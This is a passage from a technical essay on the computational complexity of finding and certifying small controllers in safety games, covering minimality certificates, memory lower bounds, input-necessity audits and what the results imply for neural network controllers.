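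The second step takes polynomial time because a small strategy is a short list of choices. Exploring the game from the initial position and recording A's choice at each new position gives this list. If there are a possible actions, there are about a to the power log_c N lists to check, which equals N to the power log_c a. This is polynomial in N when a and c are fixed. The method works for safety and Büchi games, and also for parity games with a fixed number of priorities.

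Suppose the first step produces a strategy with a million positions, c is 2 and A has two possible actions. The second step then quickly checks all strategies of up to 20 positions, of which there are about a million. But if the smallest strategy has 21 positions, the algorithm may return the one with a million, which is almost 48,000 times as large. This is still within the guarantee, which allows up to 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, positions. A smaller c gives a better guarantee, but with c = 1.1 the algorithm has to check strategies of up to 145 positions, and the number of these has 44 digits.

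Even in some small games, the guarantee rules out no winning strategy. One of the test games in Ehlers and Moldovan, about two processes that share a resource, has 141 positions for A, and the smallest winning strategy reaches 13 of them. Since 2¹³ is 8,192, far more than 141, every winning strategy meets the guarantee for c = 2. This includes the strategies that Ehlers and Moldovan obtained by picking safe moves at random, which reached 87 positions on average.

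Ehlers's overview lists the same guarantee for stand-alone machines in two-player safety games, but this method doesn't quite achieve it. A machine must also specify which state follows each input, so the number of machines with s states grows at least roughly as fast as sˢ. When s is log₂ N, sˢ equals N to the power log₂ log₂ N, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial in N. The method does work for positional strategies and for witnesses.

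### The triangle game measured in other ways

In the triangle game, A's strategies reach either 13 or 17 positions, depending on how many vertices A uses. Other measures give the same strategies very different sizes:

| Measure of size | A uses two vertices | A uses all three |
|---|---|---|
| A's reachable positions | 13 | 17 |
| States, with one fixed output per state | 3 | 4 |
| States, if the output may depend on the last input | 1 | 1 |
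| Entries in a partial strategy | 0 | 0 |

The stand-alone machine has a resting state and one state for each vertex that it outputs, so its size doesn't depend on the length of the slides. For any hypergraph, the smallest machine has one more state than the smallest cover has vertices, so minimising the number of states is still a covering problem.

*Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments* (Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues, 2011) uses almost the same game without the slides. The environment names edges forever, and the system must answer each edge with one of that edge's endpoints. A machine with k states can do this exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of size at most k. Deciding whether a machine with k states can meet a given specification is therefore NP-complete, even if the specification is a deterministic Büchi automaton.

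These are Moore machines, which have a fixed output for each state. A Mealy machine's output can also depend on the latest input, so one state is enough for the triangle game, or for the same game on any hypergraph. The machine outputs x on xy and y on yz. All the information is in its output table, which has a line for each edge and which the state count does not include.

Geeraerts and colleagues call a partial strategy winning if A wins however the missing choices are filled in. A cannot make a losing move in this game, so the controller needs no entries when written as a partial strategy, no matter how many different positions A visits.

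The one-line program "take the first vertex listed" works for A on every hypergraph. If the edges of the triangle are listed as xy, yz and xz, the program uses x and y, and play can reach 13 of A's positions. If the last edge is listed as zx instead, the same one-line program uses all three vertices, and play can reach 17.

Theorem 11 is therefore about how many positions play can reach, and it doesn't limit how short a policy's description can be. The number of reachable positions matters if the controller is a table with a line for each position, or if someone wants to inspect every reachable position. It matters much less if the controller is a program that computes its moves.

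### Partial strategies and shared memory

The other measures also have hardness results. To prove that minimising partial strategies is NP-complete, Geeraerts and colleagues translate Boolean formulas into games. B names either a variable or a clause. A then chooses true or false for a variable, or one of the literals for a clause. Either way, the token moves to a position for the chosen literal, and A has to send it back to B from there. A could instead move to a bad position and lose, so the strategy needs an entry for every literal's position that play can reach.

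With m variables and n clauses, A needs at least 2m + n entries: one for each variable, one for each clause, and one for the literal chosen for each variable. This is enough if the formula is satisfiable, because A can then answer each clause with a literal it has already made true. If the formula is unsatisfiable, at least one clause forces A to use a literal it has not chosen, which needs its own entry. For example, with three variables and two clauses, eight entries are enough only if the formula is satisfiable.

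This proof shows only that exact minimisation is hard. A never needs entries for more than m additional literals, so in these games every strategy without superfluous entries is less than 50 per cent larger than the smallest. But if one adds a move to a bad position at each of A's positions in Ehlers's hypergraph game, a partial strategy needs an entry for every reachable position, so the two measures agree. Partial strategies are then as hard to approximate within a constant factor as arena-based ones. The triangle game needed no entries only because none of its moves was dangerous.

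*Small Strategies for Safety Games* (Neider, 2011) proves that finding a smallest strategy is also NP-complete for safety games whose moves carry labels, and offers a fast heuristic for the problem.

One can also ask for a single memory that works in every arena. *How to Play Optimally for Regular Objectives?* (Bouyer, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2022) considers games in which each move has a colour and a finite automaton recognises the forbidden sequences of colours. The memory reads the colours, and A chooses moves based on the memory state and the current position. The automaton can always serve as the memory, but a smaller memory may be enough.

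For safety objectives, they find an exact condition for this. Two histories may lead to the same memory state only if one is at least as good for A as the other, meaning that every continuation that is safe after the worse history is also safe after the better one. A can then play as if the worse one had happened. In one example, A loses once the play has contained both a and b, and after that both c and d. If only a has occurred so far, A has to watch for b, and vice versa. Neither history is better than the other, so they need different memory states. The same is true of c and d once both a and b have occurred, and the smallest memory for this objective has three states.

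Checking whether a given memory is sufficient takes polynomial time, but finding the smallest one is NP-complete, for both safety objectives and reachability objectives, where A wants the sequence to occur. The proof uses the problem of finding a round trip that visits every vertex of a graph exactly once. The problem is hard because the memory must update from the colours alone, so histories that share a state must still share one after any further colour. If the updates can differ between arenas, two states are enough in the example. With such updates, the number of states needed for a safety objective is the size of the largest set of automaton states in which none is better than another, which standard matching algorithms can compute in polynomial time.

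### Small controllers against small environments

So far the environment could do anything. Deciding whether a small controller exists is still hard if the environment is known to be small as well, for example because it is another device with little memory. Kupferman and colleagues ask whether some controller with at most n states meets its specification against every environment with at most m states. They prove that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the specification is a deterministic Büchi automaton and the input is at least as long as n and m. Σ₂ᵖ contains the questions of the form "is there an x such that for every y some quickly checkable condition holds?" It includes both NP and coNP, and most researchers believe it is larger than either.

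Limiting the environment to m states makes the problem harder because it makes controllers harder to check, even though the environment is weaker. A graph search is enough to check a controller against an unrestricted environment, which can make any move at any time. An environment with m states has to react in the same way whenever it is in the same state and receives the same input. A path to failure therefore counts only if some machine with m states can produce it, so the search has to consider whole machines instead of single moves. Kupferman and colleagues show that checking a given controller against all environments of size m is coNP-complete.

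The proof uses the size limits to make the controller and the environment commit to truth values for variables. It starts from the problem of deciding whether a formula with two groups of variables, x and y, has some choice of x that makes it true for every choice of y. In the first phase, the controller has to output a long list of different letters, including either "true" or "false" for each x. It has exactly as many states as the list has letters, and each state has one fixed output, so it has no state left to output the opposite value later. The environment must do the same for y. In the second phase, the specification tests the formula on these values. The controller can win against every environment exactly when some choice of x works for all y.

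Limits on size also change what it means for a task to be impossible. Without them, if no controller meets a specification, a single environment defeats every controller. When size is limited, each environment may have a controller that succeeds against it, even though no controller succeeds against all of them. Suppose the controller has to announce each input one step in advance, and the environment has only one state, so it always sends the same input. Always announcing 1 succeeds if the environment always sends 1, and always announcing 0 succeeds if it always sends 0. But no single controller succeeds against both environments, because it has to make its first announcement before seeing any input.

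## What hardness of search implies for certificates

A person can have a small controller without searching for one. Suppose a designer secretly picks ten of 100 vertices, then builds a hypergraph game on the 100 vertices with 10,000 hyperedges, each containing at least one of the ten. The ten vertices form a cover, so the designer can immediately write down a winning strategy of size 110,012. Someone who sees only the finished game and tries every set of ten vertices has about 17 trillion sets to check.

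If the designer publishes the strategy, the rival can check it in a fraction of a second.

### Certifying that a controller is safe and small

Ehlers showed that checking a strategy takes polynomial time in every safety game on an explicit arena. The hardness of finding small strategies therefore doesn't limit the ability to certify that an existing controller is safe, or that it has at most k states.

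Small controllers also take less computation to certify. A computer checks a stand-alone machine by searching the product of the machine and the game, and the product's maximum size is proportional to the number of machine states.

A recent mathematical proof is a much larger example of the gap between finding and checking. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that this produced 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The original Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, but checking the proof is a routine computation. The proof also shows that a certificate can be far longer than the claim it supports. This can't happen with a safe controller on an explicit arena, because the controller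 is its own certificate.

### What a minimality certificate has to do

Suppose a company sells a controller with 1,000 states and claims that no safe controller has 100 states or fewer. To prove this, the company would also have to supply a minimality certificate.

A general method for such certificates needs a checker, which is a polynomial-time program that reads a game, a size k and a proposed certificate, and then accepts or rejects. It also needs a tolerance b, because the claim is only that nothing *much* smaller would do. The method has to meet two conditions:

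- If the game has a winning strategy of size at most k, the checker rejects every proposed certificate.
- If every winning strategy is larger than b·k, the checker accepts at least one certificate whose length is polynomial in the size of the game.

If the size of the smallest strategy lies between k and b·k, a certificate may or may not exist. With b = 10, for example, the method doesn't have to work for a game whose smallest strategy has size 9k. Where the method does have to work, short certificates must exist, but they don't have to be easy to find.

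### Why such certificates would imply NP = coNP

Even this modest method is impossible unless NP = coNP. The general form of the argument appears in lecture notes on lattices by Regev and Khanevsky (2004), *Limits on inapproximability*. For safety games and b = 10, it goes as follows:

1. Take any Boolean formula. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, so deciding whether it is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete.
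2. Use the construction of Dinur and colleagues to translate the formula into a hypergraph whose hyperedges have 12 vertices each. If the formula is satisfiable, slightly more than one eleventh of the vertices form a cover. If it is unsatisfiable, every cover needs almost all the vertices.
3. Use Ehlers's construction to translate the hypergraph into a safety game.
4. Let k be the size of a strategy that uses a cover of the smaller size. If the formula is satisfiable, the game has a winning strategy of size at most k. If it is unsatisfiable, every winning strategy is larger than 10k.

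A certificate that this game has no winning strategy of size k is therefore also a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. To check the proof, one repeats the translation, which takes polynomial time, and runs the checker on the resulting game. Writing G for the game and w for the certificate, the argument comes down to two lines:

formula satisfiable → G has a winning strategy of size at most k → the checker rejects every w

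formula unsatisfiable → every winning strategy of G is larger than 10k → the checker accepts some short w

Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short, quickly checkable proof that it is unsatisfiable. Since unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, every question in coNP would be in NP. Swapping yes and no answers shows that every question in NP would also be in coNP, so the two classes would be equal.

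Suppose, for example, that the hypergraph has 11,000 vertices and 100,000 hyperedges. (The real translation produces far larger hypergraphs.) Suppose also that a satisfiable formula gives a cover of 1,050 vertices, while for an unsatisfiable formula every cover has more than 10,900. Then k is about 105 million, and for an unsatisfiable formula every winning strategy has more than 1,090 million positions. The same steps work for any other constant b if the hyperedges are large enough.

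A more direct argument works for stand-alone machines and allows a much larger tolerance. It uses the game from the previous section in which a player writes truth values into a long row of blocks, with p blocks for each clause of a formula. If a formula with 300 variables is satisfiable, a machine with 301 states wins. If it is unsatisfiable and p is a million, every winning machine has more than 301 million states. A certificate that 301 states are too few would again prove that the formula is unsatisfiable. Since p can be any polynomial in the number of variables, the argument rules out a general method even if b grows as a polynomial.

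### How much tolerance is enough

Some games have short proofs that a strategy is within a given factor of the smallest possible size, provided that factor is large enough. In the games built from hyperedges of 12 vertices, the simple covering algorithm provides such proofs. If it picks 20 hyperedges that share no vertex, A needs at least 20 slides and at most 240, which is 12 times the lower bound. The list of 20 hyperedges is a short certificate that no strategy with fewer than 20 slides can win.

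Every game of this type has such a certificate, so a general method with a tolerance of 12 already exists. Karthik C.S. and Minzer's September 2026 result extends the argument against certificates to every constant below 12. A general method with a tolerance of 11.9 for these games would therefore imply NP = coNP.

Researchers have used the same implication in the opposite direction for lattices, which are regular grids of points in n-dimensional space. One problem asks how far a given point is from the nearest grid point. To show that the distance is at most d, it is enough to name a grid point that close. Showing that every grid point is much further away is harder. Goldreich and Goldwasser found a way to do this in a conversation between a prover and a checker, which Regev and Khanevsky describe:

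1. The checker secretly flips a coin. On heads it picks a random grid point, and on tails it picks one and shifts it by the given point.
2. It adds random noise of up to half of √n·d and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to tell how the coin landed.

If the given point is more than √n·d from the grid, the noise is too small for the two cases to overlap, so the prover can always answer correctly. If the distance is at most d, the cases overlap and the prover sometimes makes a mistake. *Lattice Problems in NP ∩ coNP* (Aharonov and Regev, 2005) later showed that an ordinary written certificate also exists for a factor of √n. Regev and Khanevsky conclude that approximating the distance within this factor is probably not NP-hard, because otherwise NP would equal coNP. Researchers have proved NP-hardness for safety games, so such a certificate probably doesn't exist for them.

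### The kind of reduction

This argument requires a many-one reduction, which turns each formula into a single game with the same answer. The constructions of Dinur and colleagues and of Ehlers both do this. A Cook reduction is looser, because it lets an algorithm use the answers for many games and combine them in any way. Regev and Khanevsky point out that hardness under Cook reductions isn't enough in general. For example, unsatisfiability is NP-hard under Cook reductions, because reversing the answer to whether a formula is unsatisfiable gives the answer to whether it is satisfiable. Unsatisfiability is also in coNP, but this doesn't imply that NP equals coNP.

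For small strategies, however, even a Cook reduction would be enough. Regev and Khanevsky prove that the argument still works if there are short proofs for every case except those in which the answer must be no. Here, a winning strategy of size at most b·k is itself a short proof that one exists. A proof that a formula is unsatisfiable could then list every game the reduction queries, each with either a strategy of size at most b·k or a minimality certificate. If the smallest winning strategy has size at most k, no minimality certificate passes the check, and if it is larger than b·k, there is no strategy of size at most b·k to list. If its size is between these bounds, the proof may include either one, because the reduction has to work whichever answer it gets.

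### What the limit depends on

The limit on minimality certificates needs a stronger assumption than the limit on search. P and NP could differ even if NP = coNP. Finding small strategies would then be hard, but every game would have short minimality certificates. The proof of P ≠ NP that Aaronson expects would therefore settle the question for search but not for certificates. Most researchers doubt that NP = coNP, partly because it would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, making NP, coNP, Σ₂ᵖ and all the classes above them equal.

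The limit also concerns methods meant to work for every game. If NP and coNP differ, every such method fails to give a short proof of minimality for infinitely many games, but any particular game may still have one. The urn game does, and so does the triangle game, where each vertex covers only two of the three edges.

One can always write a proof by listing every strategy of size at most k and showing how B defeats each one, but such a proof can also be long. With 60 positions and two possible moves at each, there can be about 10¹⁸ strategies to list. A computer can check a proof with 17.4 million lines of Lean, but not one with 10¹⁸ cases. Exhaustive listing is therefore useful only for small games, unless someone finds an argument that covers many strategies at once.

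### What does not follow

The smallest safe controller can be small even when it is hard to find. In the game with rows of blocks, the smallest machine for a satisfiable formula with 300 variables has at most 301 states, no matter how many blocks there are. The problem is hard only because some games have small strategies and similar-looking games do not. If every game needed a large strategy, an algorithm could answer no every time. Proving that a particular task needs a large controller takes a different kind of argument, which the next section covers.

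The results don't show that typical games are hard either, since NP-hardness concerns only the worst inputs. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the benefits people expected from P = NP.

Favorable results about very large inputs can also be irrelevant in practice. The algorithm with which OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is faster than exhaustive search on large enough formulas. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Similarly, Basu and Sabin note that a proof that P = NP might not provide an algorithm fast enough to use.

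The results also don't prevent training from finding a small controller. Training is a search, so the theorem applies to it. A training method that always found a strategy within ten times the smallest size, and always did so in polynomial time, could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. But a method can succeed on a thousand games from robotics, or on one game by luck, without contradicting the theorem.

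### Does search limit certification in practice?

One might object that the distinction between finding a controller and checking one is correct but has no practical use, because a controller must be found before it can be certified. Synthesis tools, training runs and human engineers all have limited time, so a checker only receives controllers that a limited search can find. If that search finds only large controllers, all certified controllers will be large.

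The circuits that Bloem and colleagues synthesised are evidence for this, because they were usually far larger than hand-made ones. Ehlers reports that the group had already removed every losing position from the game and used a heuristic to choose among the remaining moves. Large controllers also take longer to check, so a poor search slows certification too.

Better search would lead to smaller certified controllers, so the objection is correct on that point. But people had already made small circuits by hand for the specifications in the comparison, so such circuits were possible to find even though the heuristic missed them. A designer who already had the hand-made circuit could have certified it instead.

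A manufacturer also has to do the search only once. It can use months of computing time to find one controller and then install it in a million devices. Each customer only has to run the checker and doesn't have to trust the search. The same checker will work for controllers found by better search methods later. The recent AI proofs in mathematics follow this pattern. Aaronson now assumes that any proof released directly by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise, because both companies have repeatedly backed up their claims with Lean proofs.

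The difficulty of search does leave it uncertain how much smaller the controller could have been. Suppose a tool returns a strategy with 1,090 million positions for the hypergraph game above. Its owner can certify that the strategy is safe and has this size. Finding a strategy with 105 million positions would prove that the controller could have been that small. If no such strategy exists, there may be no short proof of that, and the owner can't tell whether the tool missed a smaller strategy or did as well as possible.

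If a rule limits controllers to k states, an applicant with a small enough controller can prove that it complies. If the rule instead requires a controller to be at most ten times as large as the smallest possible one, some applicants may comply but have no practical way to prove it.

### Proving that an input is unnecessary

A controller can also be larger than necessary because it reads inputs it doesn't need. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studies when one can remove a sensor, a model feature or a form field from a fixed system without changing any of its decisions. The remaining inputs must determine the same best action, or the same set of tied best actions, in every state the system may encounter.

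In one of his examples, a controller has eight yes-or-no sensors and chooses the action with the highest score. Only two of the sensors, x₁ and x₂, affect the scores:

| x₁ | x₂ | Brake | Steer | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Without x₂, the controller can't distinguish the first two rows, but it has to brake in one and steer in the other. These two rows prove that the controller needs x₂, and the first and third rows prove the same for x₁. If x₂ were removed anyway and the controller chose the action with the best average score, it would brake whenever x₁ is 0, because braking averages 2 and steering averages 1. If all four rows are equally likely, this changes the decision a quarter of the time.

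It is easy to prove that a controller needs an input, because a single pair of conflicting states shows it, but hard to prove that it doesn't, because that proof has to cover every state. The reverse is true for the size of a strategy on an explicit arena, where a small winning strategy is enough to prove that a larger one is unnecessary, but proving that a larger one is necessary is hard.

Simas proves that when a circuit computes the scores, checking whether a single input can be removed is coNP-complete, even with only two actions. To see why this is hard, consider a controller that acts only if some Boolean formula is true and an extra input z is on. The controller needs z exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a proof that z is unnecessary is also a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. All of Simas's completeness results use many-one reductions, so the earlier argument applies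 here too. If every unnecessary input had a short proof that it is unnecessary, NP would equal coNP.

The difficulty comes from the compact description. A table for eight sensors has 256 rows, and a computer can compare every pair of rows that differ in only one sensor. For 100 sensors the table would have about 10³⁰ rows, but a circuit describing it can still be small.

If every combination of inputs is possible, the inputs that are individually necessary are also enough together, so there is exactly one smallest set. One conflicting pair for each input in the set proves that no smaller set is enough. This changes if some combinations can't occur. In the example, if x₁ and x₂ always have the same value, either sensor alone tells the controller whether to brake or continue. An auditor then has to choose between sets as well as check them, and Simas shows that deciding whether a sufficient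 set of at most a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for circuits.

The difficulty of finding an approximately smallest set of inputs also depends on how the system is described. If the system is given as a table, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest. If it is given as a circuit of description length Λ, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than Λ/log Λ unless P = NP, even when every combination of inputs is possible.

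Simas also tested a classifier for handwritten digits that reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On the 510 distinct held-out inputs, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction. Over all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, the classifier needs 15. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas found two inputs that show why the classifier needs it. The test data therefore made five blocks look unnecessary, when only one is.

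Simas didn't have to check all 4.3 billion inputs, because the classifier is a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree gives one prediction for all inputs whose block values fall in certain ranges. To check whether some blocks can be removed, it is enough to compare every pair of leaves with different predictions. If the ranges of two such leaves overlap on every remaining block, then two inputs can match on those blocks but need different predictions. If no pair conflicts, the removal is safe. A tree with 1,000 leaves has at most about 500,000 pairs to compare.

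A designer can also avoid the audit by building the system from a chosen set of inputs. This proves that the chosen inputs are enough, but not that all of them are necessary.

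## Lower bounds on the size of the controller itself

To show that every correct controller for a task is large, one has to find something that all of them must keep track of. Suppose a controller receives a ten-digit code and has to repeat it an hour later. It must be in a different state after each of the ten billion possible codes, because otherwise it would give the same answer to two different codes. Every correct controller therefore has at least ten billion states, whether an engineer, a search algorithm or a training run produced it. Yet a program can implement such a controller with 34 bits of memory and a few lines of code. Proving that a controller needs many states is often easy, but proving that it needs a long program is much harder and leads to open questions about complexity classes.

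### How much memory a safety objective needs

Player A needs no memory when the bad positions are marked in the arena, but may need some when the objective W forbids certain sequences of coloured moves. *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn, 2022) determines exactly how much memory such an objective can require beyond knowing the current position.

In the paper's smallest example, B plays a or b, and then A plays a or b from the same position whichever B chose. A must ensure that a and b do not both occur, so it has to repeat B's choice, which takes two memory states.

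The general rule uses left quotients. The left quotient of W by a finite sequence w is the set of continuations that are still safe after w:

w⁻¹W = {ρ : w followed by ρ is in W}

The example has three left quotients, apart from the empty one that remains once A has lost:

| Colours so far | Continuations that are still safe |
|---|---|
| Neither a nor b | All that do not contain both a and b |
| a but not b | All without b |
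| b but not a | All without a |

The set in the top row contains the other two. Neither of those two contains the other, because playing a forever is safe only after a, and playing b forever is safe only after b. An antichain is a collection of sets in which no set contains another, so the largest antichain here has two members.

Colcombet and colleagues prove that if the largest antichain of left quotients has K members, A never needs more than K memory states to win a game that it can win, and in some arena it needs all K. The theorem covers every safety objective that a finite automaton can recognise, and all other safety objectives provided each position has finitely many moves. It allows a different memory for each arena, whereas the NP-complete problem is to find one memory that works in all of them.

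A can manage with K memory states as follows:

1. For each position v, list the left quotients with which A can still win from v. If A can win with some set of safe continuations, A can also win with any larger set by playing in the same way. Only the sets that contain no other set on the list therefore matter.
2. These sets form an antichain, so there are at most K of them. Number them.
3. In memory state i at position v, A plays as if the safe continuations were exactly the i-th set.
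4. After a move to v′, work out which continuations of that set remain. At least one numbered set at v′ lies inside them, and A switches to its number.

A's assumption may be too pessimistic but never too optimistic, so the play stays safe.

The other half of the theorem needs an arena in which A can't win with less memory. A's objective is that at least one of four colours never appears. B shows two of the colours, and A then names a pair. B picks a different pair from the one A named and plays the two colours outside the pair B picked. Suppose B showed 1 and 2. If A names 1 and 2, B has to pick another pair, such as 1 and 3. B then plays 2 and 4, so colour 3 never appears and A wins. If A names any other pair, B picks 1 and 2, plays 3 and 4, and wins. A therefore needs a separate memory state for each of the six pairs B can show.

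With k colours, the left quotient depends only on which colours have appeared. Different sets of the same size give left quotients that do not contain each other, and the largest antichain consists of all sets of k/2 colours, rounded down. For 20 colours, this antichain has 184,756 members.

An objective can also have infinitely many left quotients and need no memory. Suppose each move charges or drains a battery by one unit, and the charge must never fall below zero. There is one left quotient for each charge level, but a higher level allows everything a lower one does, so no antichain has more than one member. At each position, A can play as if the battery were at the lowest level from which A can still win.

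### From states to bits

The arena that forces 184,756 memory states also gives A 184,756 options, so the memory is no larger than the arena. But small arenas can force large memories too. Suppose there are m pairs of colours, and A loses if both colours of any pair appear. B picks one colour from each pair in turn, and then A does the same. Including a final loop, the arena has only 2m + 1 positions, but A has to repeat all m of B's choices and needs 2ᵐ memory states. With 30 pairs, the arena has 61 positions and A needs more than a billion memory states.

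A program for A stores 30 bits and then outputs them. In general, a controller with s bits of memory has at most 2ˢ states, so a proof that every controller needs K states shows only that every controller needs log₂ K bits of memory.

*Synthesis of Succinct Systems* (Fearnley, Peled and Schewe, 2012) makes the same point with a binary counter. An n-bit counter needs 2ⁿ states, one for each number, but a short program can add one to a number of any length. A 64-bit counter has about 18 billion billion states, yet its current state fits in eight bytes. Its specification is also short, because each bit must change exactly when all the lower bits are 1.

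Some specifications require a controller with so many states that even the number of bits needed to record the current state is large. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs of a system with phrases such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Fearnley and colleagues cite examples in which the controller needs a number of states doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formula.

This can happen in a memory test. B sends a list of n-bit words, followed by one more word, and A must say whether that word was on the list. The formula only has to express that some word on the list matches the last word bit by bit, so its length grows polynomially with n. But A must be in a different state for every possible set of words, and there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such sets. That is about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10.

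Since the number of bits is the logarithm of the number of states, every controller that passes this test needs at least 2ⁿ bits of memory. For n = 40, that is 137 gigabytes. The argument uses no unproved assumption and applies to any controller, including neural networks. The bound matters only in very long runs, because B has to send up to a trillion words to produce every possible list. If B sends a thousand words, 40,000 bits are enough.

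When an explicit arena shows which positions are bad, the controller can be a table of moves no larger than the arena. Lower bounds that exceed every polynomial are therefore possible only for succinct specifications, where a short formula or a small automaton describes an exponentially large game.

### When short specifications have short programs

Fearnley and colleagues study how large a program must be relative to its specification. They work mainly with computation tree logic (CTL), which describes the tree of all possible futures. A typical CTL property is "whatever happens, it remains possible to reset the system." A formula is satisfiable if some controller meets it.

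A controller in this model is a program with a fixed amount of memory that must write an output before it can read the next input. It is small if the sizes of its program and memory are polynomial in the length of the formula, and fast if it answers every input in polynomial time. A small controller that isn't fast may compute for exponentially many steps before each answer.

The results involve three complexity classes:

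- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time.
- P/poly contains the questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer with the help of an advice string. There is one string of polynomial length for each input length, and it may be arbitrarily hard to find. Equivalently, these are the questions that circuits of polynomial size can answer.

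PSPACE is part of EXPTIME, because an algorithm with little memory that runs for too long has to repeat an earlier configuration and is then stuck in a loop. Most researchers believe that EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE and isn't part of P/poly. Fearnley and colleagues prove two equivalences:

every satisfiable CTL formula has a small controller ⇔ PSPACE = EXPTIME

every satisfiable CTL formula has a small and fast controller ⇔ EXPTIME ⊆ P/poly

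Suppose every satisfiable CTL formula has a small controller. An algorithm could then decide whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some controller meets it, by trying every small controller. Each one may have exponentially many states when written out as a state machine, but the algorithm can generate states as needed and reuse the same memory for the next controller. The search may take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial memory. Since this decision problem is EXPTIME-complete, all of EXPTIME would then be in PSPACE.

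For the converse, Fearnley and colleagues turn the formula into a safety game with exponentially many positions, each of which has a short description. A small controller can't store a move for every position, so it stores only the current position. After each input, it tries the possible outputs until it finds one that leads to a position from which it can still win. Checking this by computing the attractor would take exponential time and memory in such a large game. If PSPACE = EXPTIME, some algorithm can do the check with polynomial memory. The controller can include that algorithm and stay small by solving the game again before every move.

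### A formula that demands a prediction

To show that small and fast controllers would put EXPTIME inside P/poly, Fearnley and colleagues construct a formula that forces the controller's first output to answer whether an alternating machine accepts within a given amount of memory. At some steps, an alternating machine accepts if at least one of the possible next steps leads to acceptance, and at others only if all of them do. Deciding whether such a machine accepts within the memory limit is EXPTIME-hard.

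For a machine with b bits of memory, the formula requires the following:

1. The environment supplies the initial contents of the memory. The controller then simulates the machine step by step, while the environment chooses which branch to follow.
2. The controller counts the steps, up to the number of configurations the machine can have. With 20 bits of memory and 10 internal states, there are about 210 million configurations, and the counter needs 28 bits.
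3. At every step the controller also outputs a bit h, which predicts whether the machine accepts from there. It must be true if the machine has accepted, and false if the counter has run out first. Otherwise, h must match the predictions at the next steps: it is true if at least one of them is true, or if all of them are, depending on the type of step.

These rules leave only one correct value for h at each step, including the first. Anyone with a small and fast controller for this formula could enter the memory contents and read the answer from the first h in polynomial time. The controller's program would serve as the advice string for that value of b, so this EXPTIME-hard question, and therefore all of EXPTIME, would be in P/poly.

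The converse again uses a controller that searches for a safe output before each move. With 30 output bits, there are about a billion possible outputs, too many for a fast controller to try, so it builds the output one bit at a time. It checks whether any safe output begins with 0, sets the first bit accordingly, and continues with the second bit. After 30 checks, the output is complete. Each check is in EXPTIME, so if EXPTIME ⊆ P/poly, the controller can do it quickly with an advice string stored in its memory.

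### Safety automata and LTL

The same equivalences hold for pure safety specifications, which are much less expressive than CTL. Fearnley and colleagues write these specifications as universal safety automata, which can follow several obligations at once and reject as soon as any of them fails. An automaton with s states can have up to 2ˢ combinations of active obligations, so it compactly describes an exponentially large safety game.

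The proof needs one change, because such an automaton checks each run separately and can't require that at least one of several futures leads to acceptance. The controller must therefore also output a next step that supports its prediction. If it predicts acceptance where one accepting branch is enough, h must still be true at the chosen step.

For LTL the results are weaker:

| Specification | Controller | Always exists if | Always exists only if |
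|---|---|---|---|
| CTL formula or safety automaton | Polynomial size | PSPACE = EXPTIME | PSPACE = EXPTIME |
| CTL formula or safety automaton | Polynomial size and response time | EXPTIME ⊆ P/poly | EXPTIME ⊆ P/poly |
| LTL formula | Exponential size | PSPACE = EXPTIME | EXPSPACE = 2EXPTIME |
| LTL formula | Exponential size and response time | EXPTIME ⊆ P/poly | No result |

"Always exists" refers to satisfiable specifications. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, and 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time. The LTL rows cover exponential-size controllers because the memory test already rules out polynomial size. The conditions in these rows no longer match because translating LTL to automata can make a specification exponentially longer.

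### What this means for neural networks

The definitions used by Fearnley and colleagues cover neural networks, although their paper does not discuss them. A network with polynomially many weights of bounded precision can compute its next output with polynomially many operations on short numbers. Any memory it carries from one step to the next, such as the hidden state of a recurrent network, also has polynomial size. The network is therefore a small and fast controller. Conversely, artificial neurons can act as AND, OR and NOT gates, so a network of polynomial size can do whatever a small and fast controller does.

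If EXPTIME isn't part of P/poly, some safety specifications therefore have correct controllers but no compact neural ones. For any polynomial limit on the number of weights, such as the cube of the specification's length, there are satisfiable specifications that every network within the limit violates in some environment. Better training can't change this, because the result holds for every choice of weights. The condition on precision is necessary because a single weight with unlimited digits could encode an entire table of moves.

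The result about P/poly doesn't apply to a network that reasons for a long time before it acts, because such a network isn't fast. But it is still a small controller if its weights and scratchpad are both of polynomial size. If PSPACE ≠ EXPTIME, there are specifications that no such network can meet, however long it runs.

These results describe how controller size grows with the length of the specification, so they give no minimum number of weights for any particular system. A specification of a few thousand symbols might have a small controller even if longer specifications of the same kind do not.

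Safety certificates also become harder to provide, because a small controller for a succinct specification can have exponentially many states to check. Suppose every satisfiable CTL formula had a small controller with a short safety certificate checkable in polynomial time. The controller and certificate would then prove that the formula is satisfiable, which would put CTL satisfiability in NP. That problem is EXPTIME-complete, so NP would equal EXPTIME. This would be even more surprising than PSPACE = EXPTIME, because NP is contained in PSPACE.

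### Whether such specifications are rare

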